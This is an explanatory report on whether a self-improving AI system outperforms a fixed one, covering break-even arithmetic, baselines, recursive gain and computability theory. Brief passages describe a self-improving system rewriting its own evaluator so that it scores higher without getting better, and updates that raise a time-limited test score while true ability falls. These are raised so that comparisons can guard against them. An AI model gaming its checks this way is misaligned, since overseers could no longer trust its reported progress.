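# Does a self-improving AI system, given enough time, outperform a fixed one?

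## What is compared, and on what terms

A self-improving AI system spends part of its time and computing power on changes to itself that carry over to its later work. A fixed system spends all of its time and computing power on the task. Its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code and stored notes stay the same throughout, though it may think longer about a problem or try it more times. A common intuition is that the self-improving system starts behind, because it spends its first hours on itself, but must catch up and win if both run long enough.

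That intuition conflates three claims. The mildest is that a self-improving system eventually outperforms a fixed one, however long that takes. A more useful claim is that it does so within a given budget, such as a week of computing. The boldest is that its progress accelerates because each improvement helps bring about the next one sooner. The first claim can be true without the third. A system that makes one good change to its own code on the first day and never makes another will overtake a fixed rival if the work goes on long enough, even though its progress doesn't accelerate. The third can also be true without the second, since a system whose improvements build on one another may accelerate all week and still be behind when the week ends.

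### From the child machine to the seed AI

Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might need fifty years to produce a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would teach one such "child machine", see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. The improver here, the part that proposes and makes the changes, is a human. But Turing also thought that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs, and he expected this in the near future. He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", a word he borrowed from atomic piles. He suggested that most minds return less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few supercritical ones turn one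 idea into a whole theory.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing, imagined having a good enough machine, rather than a human experimenter, design a better one. Good (1962) added that the machine would first be taught how it was built. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) contains the argument that people still cite: a machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later popularised the terms "recursive self-improvement" and "seed AI", a system that could start such a chain of improvements.

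Good compares machines with the human mind and argues that the machines would far surpass it. Comparing a self-improving machine with a fixed one that has the same resources is a different matter, and the result depends heavily on how one sets up the comparison.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Most current AI agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, often called a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent can inspect and edit its own scaffold, which makes the scaffold the easiest part of itself to rewrite. The possible changes differ mainly in what persists afterward.

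| What changes | Example | What later tasks inherit |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The agent finds an error in its proof and corrects it | Nothing |
| Stored notes | It writes its mistakes into a file that it will read again | The file |
| Scaffold | It rewrites the code that runs its tests | New code around the same model |
| Weights | It trains the model on its own successful solutions | A different model |
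| Improver | It rewrites the procedure that proposes all such changes | Better or worse changes in future |

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) adds to this list the evaluator, the test or judge that decides whether to keep a change. A system that rewrites its own evaluator may score higher only because the evaluator has become more lenient. Any comparison therefore needs a final test that neither system can alter.

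Extra thinking time belongs in the top row of the table. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the set of performance levels it can reach at each budget of work, for a given amount of outside information. Letting a model reason for an hour instead of a minute moves it to another point on the same performance curve, while training can change the curve itself. A model that spends an hour on one problem and keeps nothing starts the next problem unchanged. But if the agent saves what it learned to a file and reads the file next time, the change lasts, so the system is no longer fixed.

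So a system with a frozen model, one whose weights never change, is not necessarily fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against assuming that it is, because scaffold rewrites can keep widening the range of solutions that a frozen model reaches. Whether a system counts as fixed depends largely on where one draws its boundary. A growing file of notes is just a longer input if the system is the model alone, but if the system is the whole workflow, the file is part of it and writing the file is self-improvement. Sunehag allows either boundary, as long as it stays the same during the comparison. The definitions of fixed and self-improving above use the wider boundary.

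In this report, a "fixed" system is one whose weights, code and notes do not change. The definition names these parts because something underneath stays the same in every system, and an unchanging program can in principle run a changing one. Turing addressed a similar problem, which was how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules while the basic ones remain, and he offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

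Recursive self-improvement is narrower than self-improvement because the changed system must also become better at making further improvements. Published definitions vary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires a retained change that alters how the next improvement is made, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires revision of the improver. By either standard, a robot that updates its grip after each failed attempt, always by the same procedure, improves without recursion. But both definitions concern what is rewritten, and a rewritten improver can be worse than the old one. As Chen and colleagues note, the ability to edit an improver does not make it more effective. A definition that requires the system to get better at improving itself is harder to satisfy and closer to what Good had in mind.

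### Three opponents

The easiest baseline for a self-improving system to beat is its own starting version, left unchanged and given the usual amount of computation per task. Beating it shows that the final system is better than the initial one, but not whether self-improvement was a good use of the resources.

A stronger baseline is the same fixed system with more search. It receives as much computation as the self-improving system spends on changing itself, and uses it to think longer or to draw many answers and keep the best (repeated sampling). Chen and colleagues call this kind of baseline a budget-matched comparator. Choosing the best answer requires some way to tell which is best, so both systems should have access to the same tests. If only the self-improving system can test its attempts with a checker, the comparison partly measures the value of the checker.

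The last comparison system improves itself, but through an improver that never changes. It can rewrite its notes, scaffold or weights indefinitely. Many useful systems work this way, and if one outperformed a system that also rewrites its improver, that rewriting would have been wasted effort. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the cleanest version, which keeps the initial improver in place while the rest of the system develops. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for such experiments, offers a looser version, with a "Self" configuration in which the evolving system makes its own updates and a "Teacher" configuration in which a fixed outside improver makes them. If the teacher is a stronger model than the evolving system, the "Teacher" configuration may do better because of that strength and not because the improver is fixed.

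### What both sides get

Elapsed time and computation are the obvious resources to equalise, but equalising one does not equalise the other. Many agents working in parallel can finish sooner while using more computation in total. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that, on one benchmark, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes) as a single agent to reach the same score. Tokens and money are only proxies for the work done, since a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

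Outside information can matter more than either. Sunehag describes a procedure that looks for one particular string of *n* bits by testing candidates in order. With a hint of λ bits, the search takes up to 2<sup>*n*−λ</sup> tests. A 20-bit string takes at most 1,048,576 tests without a hint and at most 1,024 with a ten-bit hint. A self-improving system that reads documentation, receives correct answers or consults a better model between rounds is getting such hints, and the fixed system should have them too.

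Human help is the resource that comparisons most easily overlook. People choose the tasks, repair the broken runs and decide when to stop. Sunehag proposes counting human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. A round of improvement takes at least as long as the larger of two quantities: human work divided by the rate at which people do it, and machine work divided by the machine's rate. Suppose a round needs 40 hours from a researcher and 10 hours of computing, and automation cuts the researcher's share to 20 hours but doubles the computing to 20. If the two can run side by side, the round now takes 20 hours instead of 40 but uses twice as much computing, so whether the change is an improvement depends on which of these is measured.

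Both systems should start with the results of any work done before the comparison begins, such as the model's original training.

### Three ways to win

Which system wins may depend on whether they are compared by final ability, total output, or time taken to reach a target. In a hypothetical case where all problems are equally difficult, a fixed system solves 10 an hour. A self-improving system spends its first five hours working on its own tools, solves none in that time, and then solves 15 an hour.

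| Measure | Fixed system | Self-improving system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ability, after 12 hours | 10 an hour | 15 an hour | Self-improving |
| Total output, after 12 hours | 120 problems | 105 problems | Fixed |
| Time to solve 60 problems | 6 hours | 9 hours | Fixed |
| Time to solve 300 problems | 30 hours | 25 hours | Self-improving |

The systems are the same in every row. At hour twelve, a researcher who reports only final ability would say that self-improvement had succeeded, but a customer who needed as many solutions as possible by then would have been better off with the fixed system. The two systems' totals are equal at hour fifteen, when each has solved 150 problems.

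A comparison of final ability must also specify how much computation each system may use during the final test. One chess engine may beat another when both have a second per move but lose when both have an hour. Testing at only one setting can therefore miss a change in ranking at another.

The test tasks also must not have been used to choose the changes. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of breaking this rule for a loop that scores 99 proposed changes, none of them better than the original, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the scoring errors are random and independent, the loop will accept about four of these useless changes on average. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the apparent gain will average 2.5 times their standard deviation. The expected gain on fresh tasks, with unbiased marking, is zero.

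### When improvement becomes recursive

A system can get better at its task in every round even if each round takes as much work as the one before. Showing that each improvement makes the next one easier requires a separate test. Sunehag does this by treating the production of a better system as its own task and counting the work it requires.

Call the system that makes the change the producer and the changed system the successor. Sunehag's "positive recursive gain" sets two conditions. The producer must have contributed to the result, so that altering some part of it would alter how the successor comes about. The successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the producer would need, given the same outside information. Writing *w*(S, *q*) for the least work with which system S can produce an improvement of size *q*, this means

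*w*(successor, *q*) < *w*(producer, *q*).

Alternatively, the successor may achieve a larger improvement than the producer could with the same amount of work. Sunehag uses "recursive improvement" to mean a chain of such gains from one generation to the next, with the evaluator, the boundary and the way of counting work held constant.

His own example is a program that looks up binary words in an unordered catalogue. As it searches, it splits the entries by their successive bits and keeps both groups, so a later search can start from a group that an earlier one set aside. Each round makes two more words findable within a fixed budget and takes less work than the round before. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, but it meets the definition, which therefore does not require great intelligence.

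To make improvements "comparable", Sunehag measures each one from the level of the system that makes it, rather than against an absolute target. If an agent starts at 50% on a test and the target is 60%, a successor already at 58% will reach it easily even if it is no better at improving anything. In his definitions, only the common evaluator determines whether a step from 90% to 95% is comparable with one from 50% to 55%. Points usually become harder to win near the top of a test, so a system might fail the criterion there even though it is improving itself more skilfully than before.

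The criterion is also hard to apply. *w* is the least work over all successful runs, so a single successful run gives only an upper limit on it, and running the producer and the successor once each does not show which has the lower *w*. With a fixed prompt, one can instead run each system repeatedly and estimate how much work it needs to succeed, say, nine times in ten. Sunehag defines a version of the criterion for such sampled procedures. Even in the exact version, the number of savings is limited when the size of the improvement is fixed. If the first improvement takes 100 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, there can be at most 99 savings. After that, further recursive gain has to come from larger improvements or from a change in the information supplied.

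A system can pass the test even if its improver has not got better. Chen and colleagues describe two starting systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a run moves from A to B, its later gain is eight times its earlier one, whether or not the improver got better. Under Sunehag's criterion, this counts as recursive gain if A helped produce B, because the whole system has become easier to improve. He requires a separate replacement test before crediting the gain to any one inherited part. To isolate the improver, Chen and colleagues ask for a "swap test", in which researchers apply the earlier and later improvers to the same starting system on the same budget and compare the results. Of the 26 studies in their survey that claimed a better improver, 4 had made that comparison.

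Measuring recursive gain and measuring progress per year can also give different results. Sunehag points out that progress may speed up from year to year even as each comparable improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the supply of people, machines and shared results grows faster than the work required. A laboratory that releases better models at shorter intervals may have recursive gain, a larger budget, or both.

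## How long self-improvement takes to pay for itself

In the earlier example, the self-improving system spent five hours on its tools, became 50% faster and drew level with the fixed system at hour fifteen. That hour follows from a general rule. A system does no tasks while it improves itself, so a round of improvement that takes *c* hours costs it *c* hours of work. If the round raises its work rate by a share *g* (0.5 for a 50% gain), each later hour brings in an extra *g* hours' worth of work at the old rate. Earning back the loss therefore takes *c*/*g* hours. Adding the round itself, the round pays only if the time left exceeds

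*c* + *c*/*g* = *c*(1 + *g*)/*g*.

With *c* = 5 and *g* = 0.5, this gives 5 + 10 = 15 hours.

The threshold does not depend on the system's starting rate. When the gain is small, *c*/*g* makes up nearly all of the threshold. A one-hour round that adds 1% has a threshold of 101 hours, close to the 110 hours for a ten-hour round that adds 10%. If the fixed system cannot do a task at all, any improvement that makes the task possible is an infinite gain in rate, so *c*/*g* is zero. The self-improving system then needs only enough time to finish the round and do the task.

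### Nine rounds in 200 hours

Suppose a fixed system completes one task an hour. A self-improving system starts at the same rate but can stop work for a ten-hour round that raises its current rate by 10%. A round increases the total number of tasks completed only if more than 110 hours remain when it starts. With 200 hours in all, the system should therefore start a round every ten hours from hour 0 to hour 80. A tenth round at hour 90, with exactly 110 hours left, would not change the total.

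| Rounds before work starts | Hours left for tasks | Tasks an hour | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 3 | 170 | 1.33 | 226 |
| 6 | 140 | 1.77 | 248 |
| 9 | 110 | 2.36 | 259 |
| 12 | 80 | 3.14 | 251 |
| 15 | 50 | 4.18 | 209 |
| 18 | 20 | 5.56 | 111 |

Eighteen rounds produce the most capable system in the table but the least work. Even the best plan, nine rounds, trails the fixed system for most of its course. The self-improving system completes no tasks in the first 90 hours and catches up only at about hour 156. If both were switched off at hour 150, the fixed system would have done 150 tasks and the self-improving one about 141. A plan made for 150 hours would have stopped the improvement after four rounds and finished with 161 tasks.

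It is generous to assume that every round of improvement takes the same time and brings the same percentage gain. With 1,000 hours, the same rule gives 89 rounds and about 531,000 completed tasks, so the result for a long job depends almost entirely on whether the gains continue (the equations for compounding improvement cover this). The rule fails when there is no deadline, because there are always more than 110 hours left and a system following it would improve itself forever without doing a task. A system that instead spends half of every hour on tasks and half on improvement overtakes the fixed system in total tasks completed at about hour 280.

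Demaine, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Cookie Clicker*, proved the same rule for an online game in which players bake cookies and spend them on items that bake more. Suppose an item costs *y* cookies and adds *x* to the baking rate *G*, and the player needs *M* cookies to finish. The player should buy if *M*/*y* is at least 1 + *G*/*x*. This is the break-even rule with *c* = *y*/*G*, *g* = *x*/*G* and *M*/*G* as the time left, except that a tie counts in favour of buying. They also proved that under the best plan the player buys each item as soon as they can afford it, then stops buying and only bakes, because an item bought late costs the same but has less time to bake. In the actual game, each further copy of an item costs 15% more than the last, so the number of copies worth buying grows only with the logarithm of the goal. By their formula, a goal ten times larger justifies at most 17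 more copies.

### A measured break-even

The rule also works with money in place of hours. In *SkillMOO*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one agent edit a coding agent's "skills", the folders of instructions and scripts it loads for a particular kind of task. On the 12 tasks where any version succeeded, the search for a better set of skills cost between $1.76 and $13.73 per task. They divided that cost by the saving on each later run and found that the search paid for itself after 5 to 682 reuses, with a median of 45. The savings varied more than the search costs did. On one build-repair task the new skills saved about 51 cents a run, and on another only about two cents.

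Those figures compare the edited skills with the original ones. An agent with no skills cost less per run than one with the edited skills on every task, so by that comparison the search never pays for itself. However, agents with the edited skills succeeded more often, passing 39% of runs on average across all 16 tasks, against 21% with no skills.

A self-improvement run that uses many tokens can add little to each later use if its results are reused often enough. In *Skill∞* (2026), one run used about as many tokens as eleven ordinary skill optimisations. Spread over the 83 skills it later helped to optimise, this added less than 15% to the tokens used for each. By contrast, in *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tested three methods that used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves.

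### Gains with a ceiling

Improvements usually get harder to find. Suppose the first round still adds 10%, but each gain after that is half the one before: 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However many rounds the system completes, its rate approaches

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

times the starting rate and never passes it.

Suppose the system also permanently spends a quarter of its time testing possible changes. It works at up to 1.21 times its old speed for the other three-quarters, so it settles at about 0.91 tasks an hour, compared with one for the fixed system. It falls further behind every hour and never overtakes, even though it is more capable than the fixed system after its first round of improvement. A system that ends up *m* times as fast and keeps spending a share *h* of its time on improvement overtakes a fixed one only if (1 − *h*) × *m* is greater than 1. Here, *h* would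 have to be below about 17.6%.

The system can eventually make up any finite deficit if it stops testing and keeps its gains, because it then works at close to 1.21 times the starting rate. It can use the break-even rule to decide when to stop. If each round takes ten hours, the first is worthwhile only if more than 110 hours remain when it begins. The threshold is 210 hours for the second round, 410 for the third, 810 for the fourth and 1,610 for the fifth. With 200 hours, the system should do one round and finish with 209 tasks. With 1,000 hours, it should do four and finish with about 1,151. Each further round needs roughly twice as much remaining time as the one before, and the total advantage never exceeds about 21%.

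This calculation assumes that the gain from the next round is known. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, estimated this gain from data for a related problem, revising a single answer. They had three language models revise code for ten rounds on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round added about the same cost. From these runs they estimated how much another revision would add at each level of quality. They proved that, if returns diminish as they did in the data, the best policy is to stop once the code reaches a certain score. On 50 new tasks, this policy did better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and at every weighting of quality against cost that they tried.

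Their stopping score doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, because only one final answer counts. A lasting change is harder to evaluate because it affects all later work, so the system has to forecast the amount of that work as well as the gain. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists how to divide a fixed budget and when to stop among the open problems.

### Working against a deadline

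If half of all ten-hour rounds add 10% and the other half add nothing, the average gain is 5%, and the threshold rises from 110 hours to 210. Rounds may also take longer than planned. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) analyses an agent that divides its effort between thinking, which yields a result only after further steps, and doing, which may fail. With unlimited time, thinking is the safe choice. As the deadline approaches, the agent becomes less likely to finish those steps in time, and at some point it does better to start doing, despite the risk of failure.

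A system should therefore behave more and more like a fixed one as its deadline approaches. That deadline can come before the work ends. If a new model will replace the current one in 100 hours and make its scaffold useless, a ten-hour round of improvement that raises the scaffold's output by 10% won't make up for the time it takes, even if the tasks continue for years.

### The option to stay the same

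A more general argument for self-improvement doesn't require an estimate of the gains. A self-improving system can reject every proposed change and do exactly what the fixed system does, so its best plan cannot be worse than the fixed system's, apart from the overhead of proposing and testing changes. If it normally completes one task an hour and spends ten hours looking for improvements without finding any, it falls ten tasks behind, and it will still be ten tasks behind after a year. The gain from a successful search grows the longer the system works.

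*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave this argument a mathematical form. It describes a machine that works on its task while also searching for proofs about its own program. The machine rewrites the program only after proving that doing so now yields more expected reward over the rest of its life than leaving the program as it is, after accounting for all computation, including the proof search. This makes the break-even rule part of the proof, so a rewrite fails if too little time remains for its gains to outweigh the computation it requires. Leaving the program alone also keeps open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't simply take the first gain it finds.

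Even this proof does not guarantee that the machine will outperform a fixed system. It compares the rewritten machine with the current one, which already runs a proof searcher, while a fixed system spends no computation on proof search. Schmidhuber also notes that the machine cannot benefit from improvements that it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory.

The argument depends on a reliable evaluator, because being able to reject changes protects a system only if it can recognise bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. Meeting either requirement alone is easy. A test that rejects everything never lets in a bad change, but it turns the self-improving system into a fixed one with extra overhead.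 To outperform a fixed system, a self-improving one has to accept some changes, so it needs a test that is right often enough.

Tests need time limits to be practical, but a program's score within the limit can differ from its score without one. Moser and colleagues' construction shows how wide this gap can get. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates the test score is 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. The system could have stayed as it was at every step, but it changed because each update raised its test score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in this case.

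Smaller errors also lengthen the wait. If one of every three accepted changes lowers the rate by 10% and the other two raise it by 10%, the average gain is 3.3% a round, and a ten-hour round takes more than 310 hours on average to make up for the time spent on it.

### Waiting for faster computers

Astronomers met a similar choice between starting now and starting later with something better. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should put off buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. If a job would take *N* months on today's machine and the researcher waits *s* months before buying, it finishes after

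*s* + *N* × 2<sup>−*s*/18</sup> months.

A researcher who waits *s* months will finish no later than one who starts immediately only if *N* is at least *s*/(1 − 2<sup>−*s*/18</sup>). This is the break-even rule again, with the wait as the cost *c* and the faster machine as the gain. As the wait shrinks towards zero, the threshold falls to 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, so any shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once. For a longer job, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, and the computation then takes 26 months regardless of *N*. For example, the best wait for a job of 41.2 months is a year, which finishes it a little over three months sooner than starting immediately.

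Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applies the same reasoning to training an AI model by a fixed deadline. Starting later gives access to better hardware but leaves less time to use it. If only hardware improves, the best length for the run is one divided by the yearly growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, which works out to about 3.55 years. But algorithms improve much faster than hardware. In a later estimate, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as cost-effective. The best length then fell to 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2), so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

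The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement, but the progress comes from a different source. Chip makers improve their products without any work from the astronomer, whereas a self-improving system has to use its own computing for each gain. The fixed system's owner can also buy the faster computer, so the waiting calculation gives no reason to expect a self-improving system to outperform the fixed one. Waiting longer doesn't make chips improve any faster, but a system that gets better at improving itself might shorten its next round of improvement.

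The astronomer can at least plan using a published trend, Moore's law. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation for physicists, warns that this trend is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A self-improving system has to extrapolate from its own few rounds of improvement, which is a much shorter record.

### When "given enough time" is true

Given enough time, a self-improving system outperforms a fixed one if it finds an improvement in a finite amount of time, keeps it, and afterwards spends little enough time on further improvement that it still completes more work per hour than the fixed system. The work must also last long enough. In a job of only 100 tasks, a fixed system that does one task an hour finishes in 100 hours. A system that starts at the same rate but first spends ten hours making itself 10% faster finishes almost an hour later. Giving both systems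 more time doesn't change this, because there are no tasks left.

If the work never ends and the system can stop improving at any time, the claim is trivial, because almost any system that can be improved at all would satisfy it. A single ten-hour round that makes the system 0.1% faster is enough. The system catches up with the fixed one after 10,010 hours, or nearly fourteen months of continuous work, and then stays ahead by a margin that never exceeds 0.1%.

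A self-improving system never outperforms a fixed one if there is nothing left to gain, because searching for improvements puts it behind and it never catches up. The same is true if it cannot stop running tests that use more resources than they gain, if its evaluator keeps accepting harmful changes, or if each improvement becomes obsolete before it makes up for the resources used to find it. More time doesn't help in any of these cases, and a system that keeps running wasteful tests or accepting harmful changes falls further behind.

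## What computability theory says about fixed and self-rewriting programs

Letting programs rewrite themselves does not expand the set of tasks computers can do, because a fixed program can simulate any self-rewriting one. Turing's universal machine, the theoretical forerunner of the modern computer, reads a description of any other machine and carries out that machine's steps. An interpreter for a programming language works the same way. Its own code never changes, and it stores the programs it runs as data. If one of those programs edits its own text, the interpreter reads the edited text at the next step.

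*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a fixed program can solve any yes-or-no problem that a self-improving agent can when both have the same outside help. Lu puts everything about the agent that can change into one finite description, which covers its solver, scaffold, memory, training code, evaluator, improver and history. A rule turns each description into the next. If a computer with access to some resource, such as a database or a source of correct answers, can carry out that rule, then one fixed program with the same access can simulate the agent's whole history, however often the agent replaces its improver. The fixed program can therefore correctly answer every case of a yes-or-no problem if the agent can. Neither can solve the halting problem for programs with that access, which is the problem of determining whether any given one will ever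 stop.

The proof has to cover how the agent chooses each new solver, as well as the solvers themselves. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

A program can eventually give the right answer to every case of the halting problem, without changing its own code, if it is allowed to revise its answers. It outputs "never stops", runs the program in question step by step, and changes its answer if that program stops. It cannot in general determine whether its current "never stops" is final. This method works because it does not have to signal when its answer is final, and a fixed program can drop that requirement as easily as a self-rewriting one.

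None of this limits practical improvement. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores the answers to more and more cases of a problem it can already solve slowly. The number of cases it answers quickly can grow forever, but the set of problems it can solve stays the same. An agent that passes questions to a new outside source, by contrast, can gain abilities without changing its code.

### A fixed rule against a self-revised one

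Lu also ran a small experiment on speed. The task was to learn a hidden rule that classifies 12-bit strings by whether a fixed set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. A teacher gives the correct answer for any string a program asks about, and 12 well-chosen questions are enough to determine the rule. All the query programs Lu compared asked exactly 12 questions and ended with a perfect solver, but they differed in how early they determined the answers for the most likely inputs.

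Most inputs came from a family of 64 strings, and that family changed without warning after the third of six rounds. The table covers the three rounds after the change. It shows the share of inputs whose answers were already certain just before each question, averaged over the 12 questions.

| Query program | What it does | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Asks a list of questions chosen before the first round | 9.4% |
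| Restarted | Searches for edits to a plain list, afresh each round | 45.5% |
| Revised | Keeps its list from round to round and edits it | 49.7% |
| Greedy | Builds a new list each round from that round's inputs | 53.2% |

The revised program recovered most of what the frozen one lost, and it did better by keeping its earlier list than by restarting. The greedy program did better still, and took 0.50 milliseconds a round against the revised program's 4.67. Its rule for building a list never changes and it keeps nothing between rounds, so it is a fixed system that responds to its input. No order of questions could have beaten its 53.2%. The frozen program did badly because it ignored the new inputs, and rewriting the list was the slower of two remedies. Lu's improver also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test recursive improvement, and a puzzle this small is weak evidence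 about the resources real agents need.

### Levin search

A fixed program that can imitate any other might still be hopelessly slow. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin found a limit on how slow it has to be, for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. His method tries every possible program. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version that runs them one after another:

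1. Start with a budget of *t* = 2 steps.
2. Take every program of at most log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits, shortest first, and run each program of length *l* for *t*/2<sup>*l*</sup> steps.
3. Check any answer that a program produces, and stop if it is correct.
4. Otherwise double *t* and return to step 2.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. The method uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares can't add up to more than the time available.

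Suppose the best program for the problem has *l* bits and needs *t*\* steps, including the check. It gets enough time once the budget reaches 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*\*. All the rounds up to then add up to less than twice the last budget, so the whole search takes less than

2<sup>*l*+1</sup> × *t*\*

steps. Because the budget moves in doublings it may overshoot, which can at most double this figure again.

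If a 100-bit program would take one second, the bound for Levin search is 2<sup>101</sup> seconds, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. That is nearly six trillion times the age of the universe. For a 20-bit program that would also take one second, the bound is 24 days. A twelve-letter word takes up about 100 bits, so most useful programs are much longer than that.

Levin's fixed method runs all possible programs, including self-improving ones. If a 100-bit program can rewrite itself and solve the problem within a day, Levin's method also solves it, within about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> days. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. That standard ignores constant factors, even ones as large as 10<sup>30</sup>, so self-improvement offers no advantage under it.

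The constant depends on the program's length, so it shrinks quickly if the system can describe the program more briefly. Chedid recalls a 1985 proposal by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind this kind of search. The system keeps its solutions to earlier problems and writes new programs as lists of references to them. If references cut a 100-bit program to 30 bits, the factor falls from 2<sup>101</sup> to 2<sup>31</sup>, and the bound for a one-second program to 68 years. A system that keeps such a library is self-improving under the definitions above, even if its search method never changes.

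*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports an experiment with a searcher of this kind. It first solved simpler tasks and stored the code that worked, then reused that code to learn a general program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves with *n* disks. The searcher spends half its time on programs that build on its latest stored solution and half on fresh ones, so stored code that is useless for a new task slows the search by only a small constant factor.

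### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers. Some problems have no such check, and even when one exists, the search must run it a vast number of times. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the huge multiplying factor by searching for proofs about programs instead of testing their answers. His algorithm starts from a program that is correct but may be slow, and it runs three processes side by side.

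The first process spends 10% of the time going through all possible proofs in a formal system and recording each program proven to give the same answers as the original within a stated time. The second spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the given input. The third spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then two, then four, and so on, starting over each time.

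Let *p* be any program that provably gives the same answers, and let *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) be a provable limit on its running time for input *x*. Hutter's theorem says that his algorithm's running time on *x* is at most

5 × *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) + *d<sub>p</sub>* × (time to calculate *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*)) + *c<sub>p</sub>*.

The 5 comes from the schedule. Doubling and starting over can multiply the running time by up to four, and running at 80% of full speed raises that factor to five. The result holds for every such *p*, whether or not anyone has found it yet. If someone could prove that a much faster method of multiplying large matrices exists, Hutter's fixed algorithm would already be within about a factor of five of it on large enough matrices.

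The drawback is the size of the two constants. They don't depend on the input, but *d<sub>p</sub>* doubles with every bit in the program and its time limit, and *c<sub>p</sub>* more than doubles with every bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, *c<sub>p</sub>* includes the factor 40 × 2<sup>1001</sup>, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>302</sup>. No computer will ever handle inputs large enough to make this term negligible. Chedid gives a simpler algorithm with a bound that lacks the huge additive terms. However, his derivation assumes that the search stops within *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) steps. The algorithm doesn't reach a proof of *L* bits until its budget is at least 2<sup>*L*</sup>, so the bound leaves out the time the search still needs to find the proof.

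Without memory, the algorithm restarts its proof search on every input. Hutter notes that the search doesn't depend on the input, so the algorithm can save its progress and continue from there on the next one, incurring *c<sub>p</sub>* only once. Because later runs build on this saved work, the algorithm becomes a self-improving system with a fixed improver, and *c<sub>p</sub>* is the initial computation that later savings must offset in the break-even rule.

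### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. His speed-up theorem covers any computable degree of speed-up, such as cutting a running time of *n* steps to log *n*. For each degree, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end.

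Blum's theorem shows that some problems have an endless sequence of ever faster programs, but as Hutter points out, no program can compute that sequence. So no method of self-rewriting is guaranteed to keep finding faster programs, even though a system that did would get further and further ahead of a fixed one. Hutter's own theorem is compatible with Blum's because it compares his algorithm only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved.

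### The Gödel machine

Hutter's proof searcher can find a faster program for the task but cannot replace itself. The Gödel machine, described earlier, can replace itself, but it rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the strictest mathematical form of self-improvement. Schmidhuber builds the machine from a set of axioms, a proof searcher and a switch.

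The axioms describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the machine's initial software, the resources its actions use and the rewards they bring, and whatever its designers assume about the environment, including probabilities. They also define the goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible future. The axioms can include the machine's own code without circularity because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

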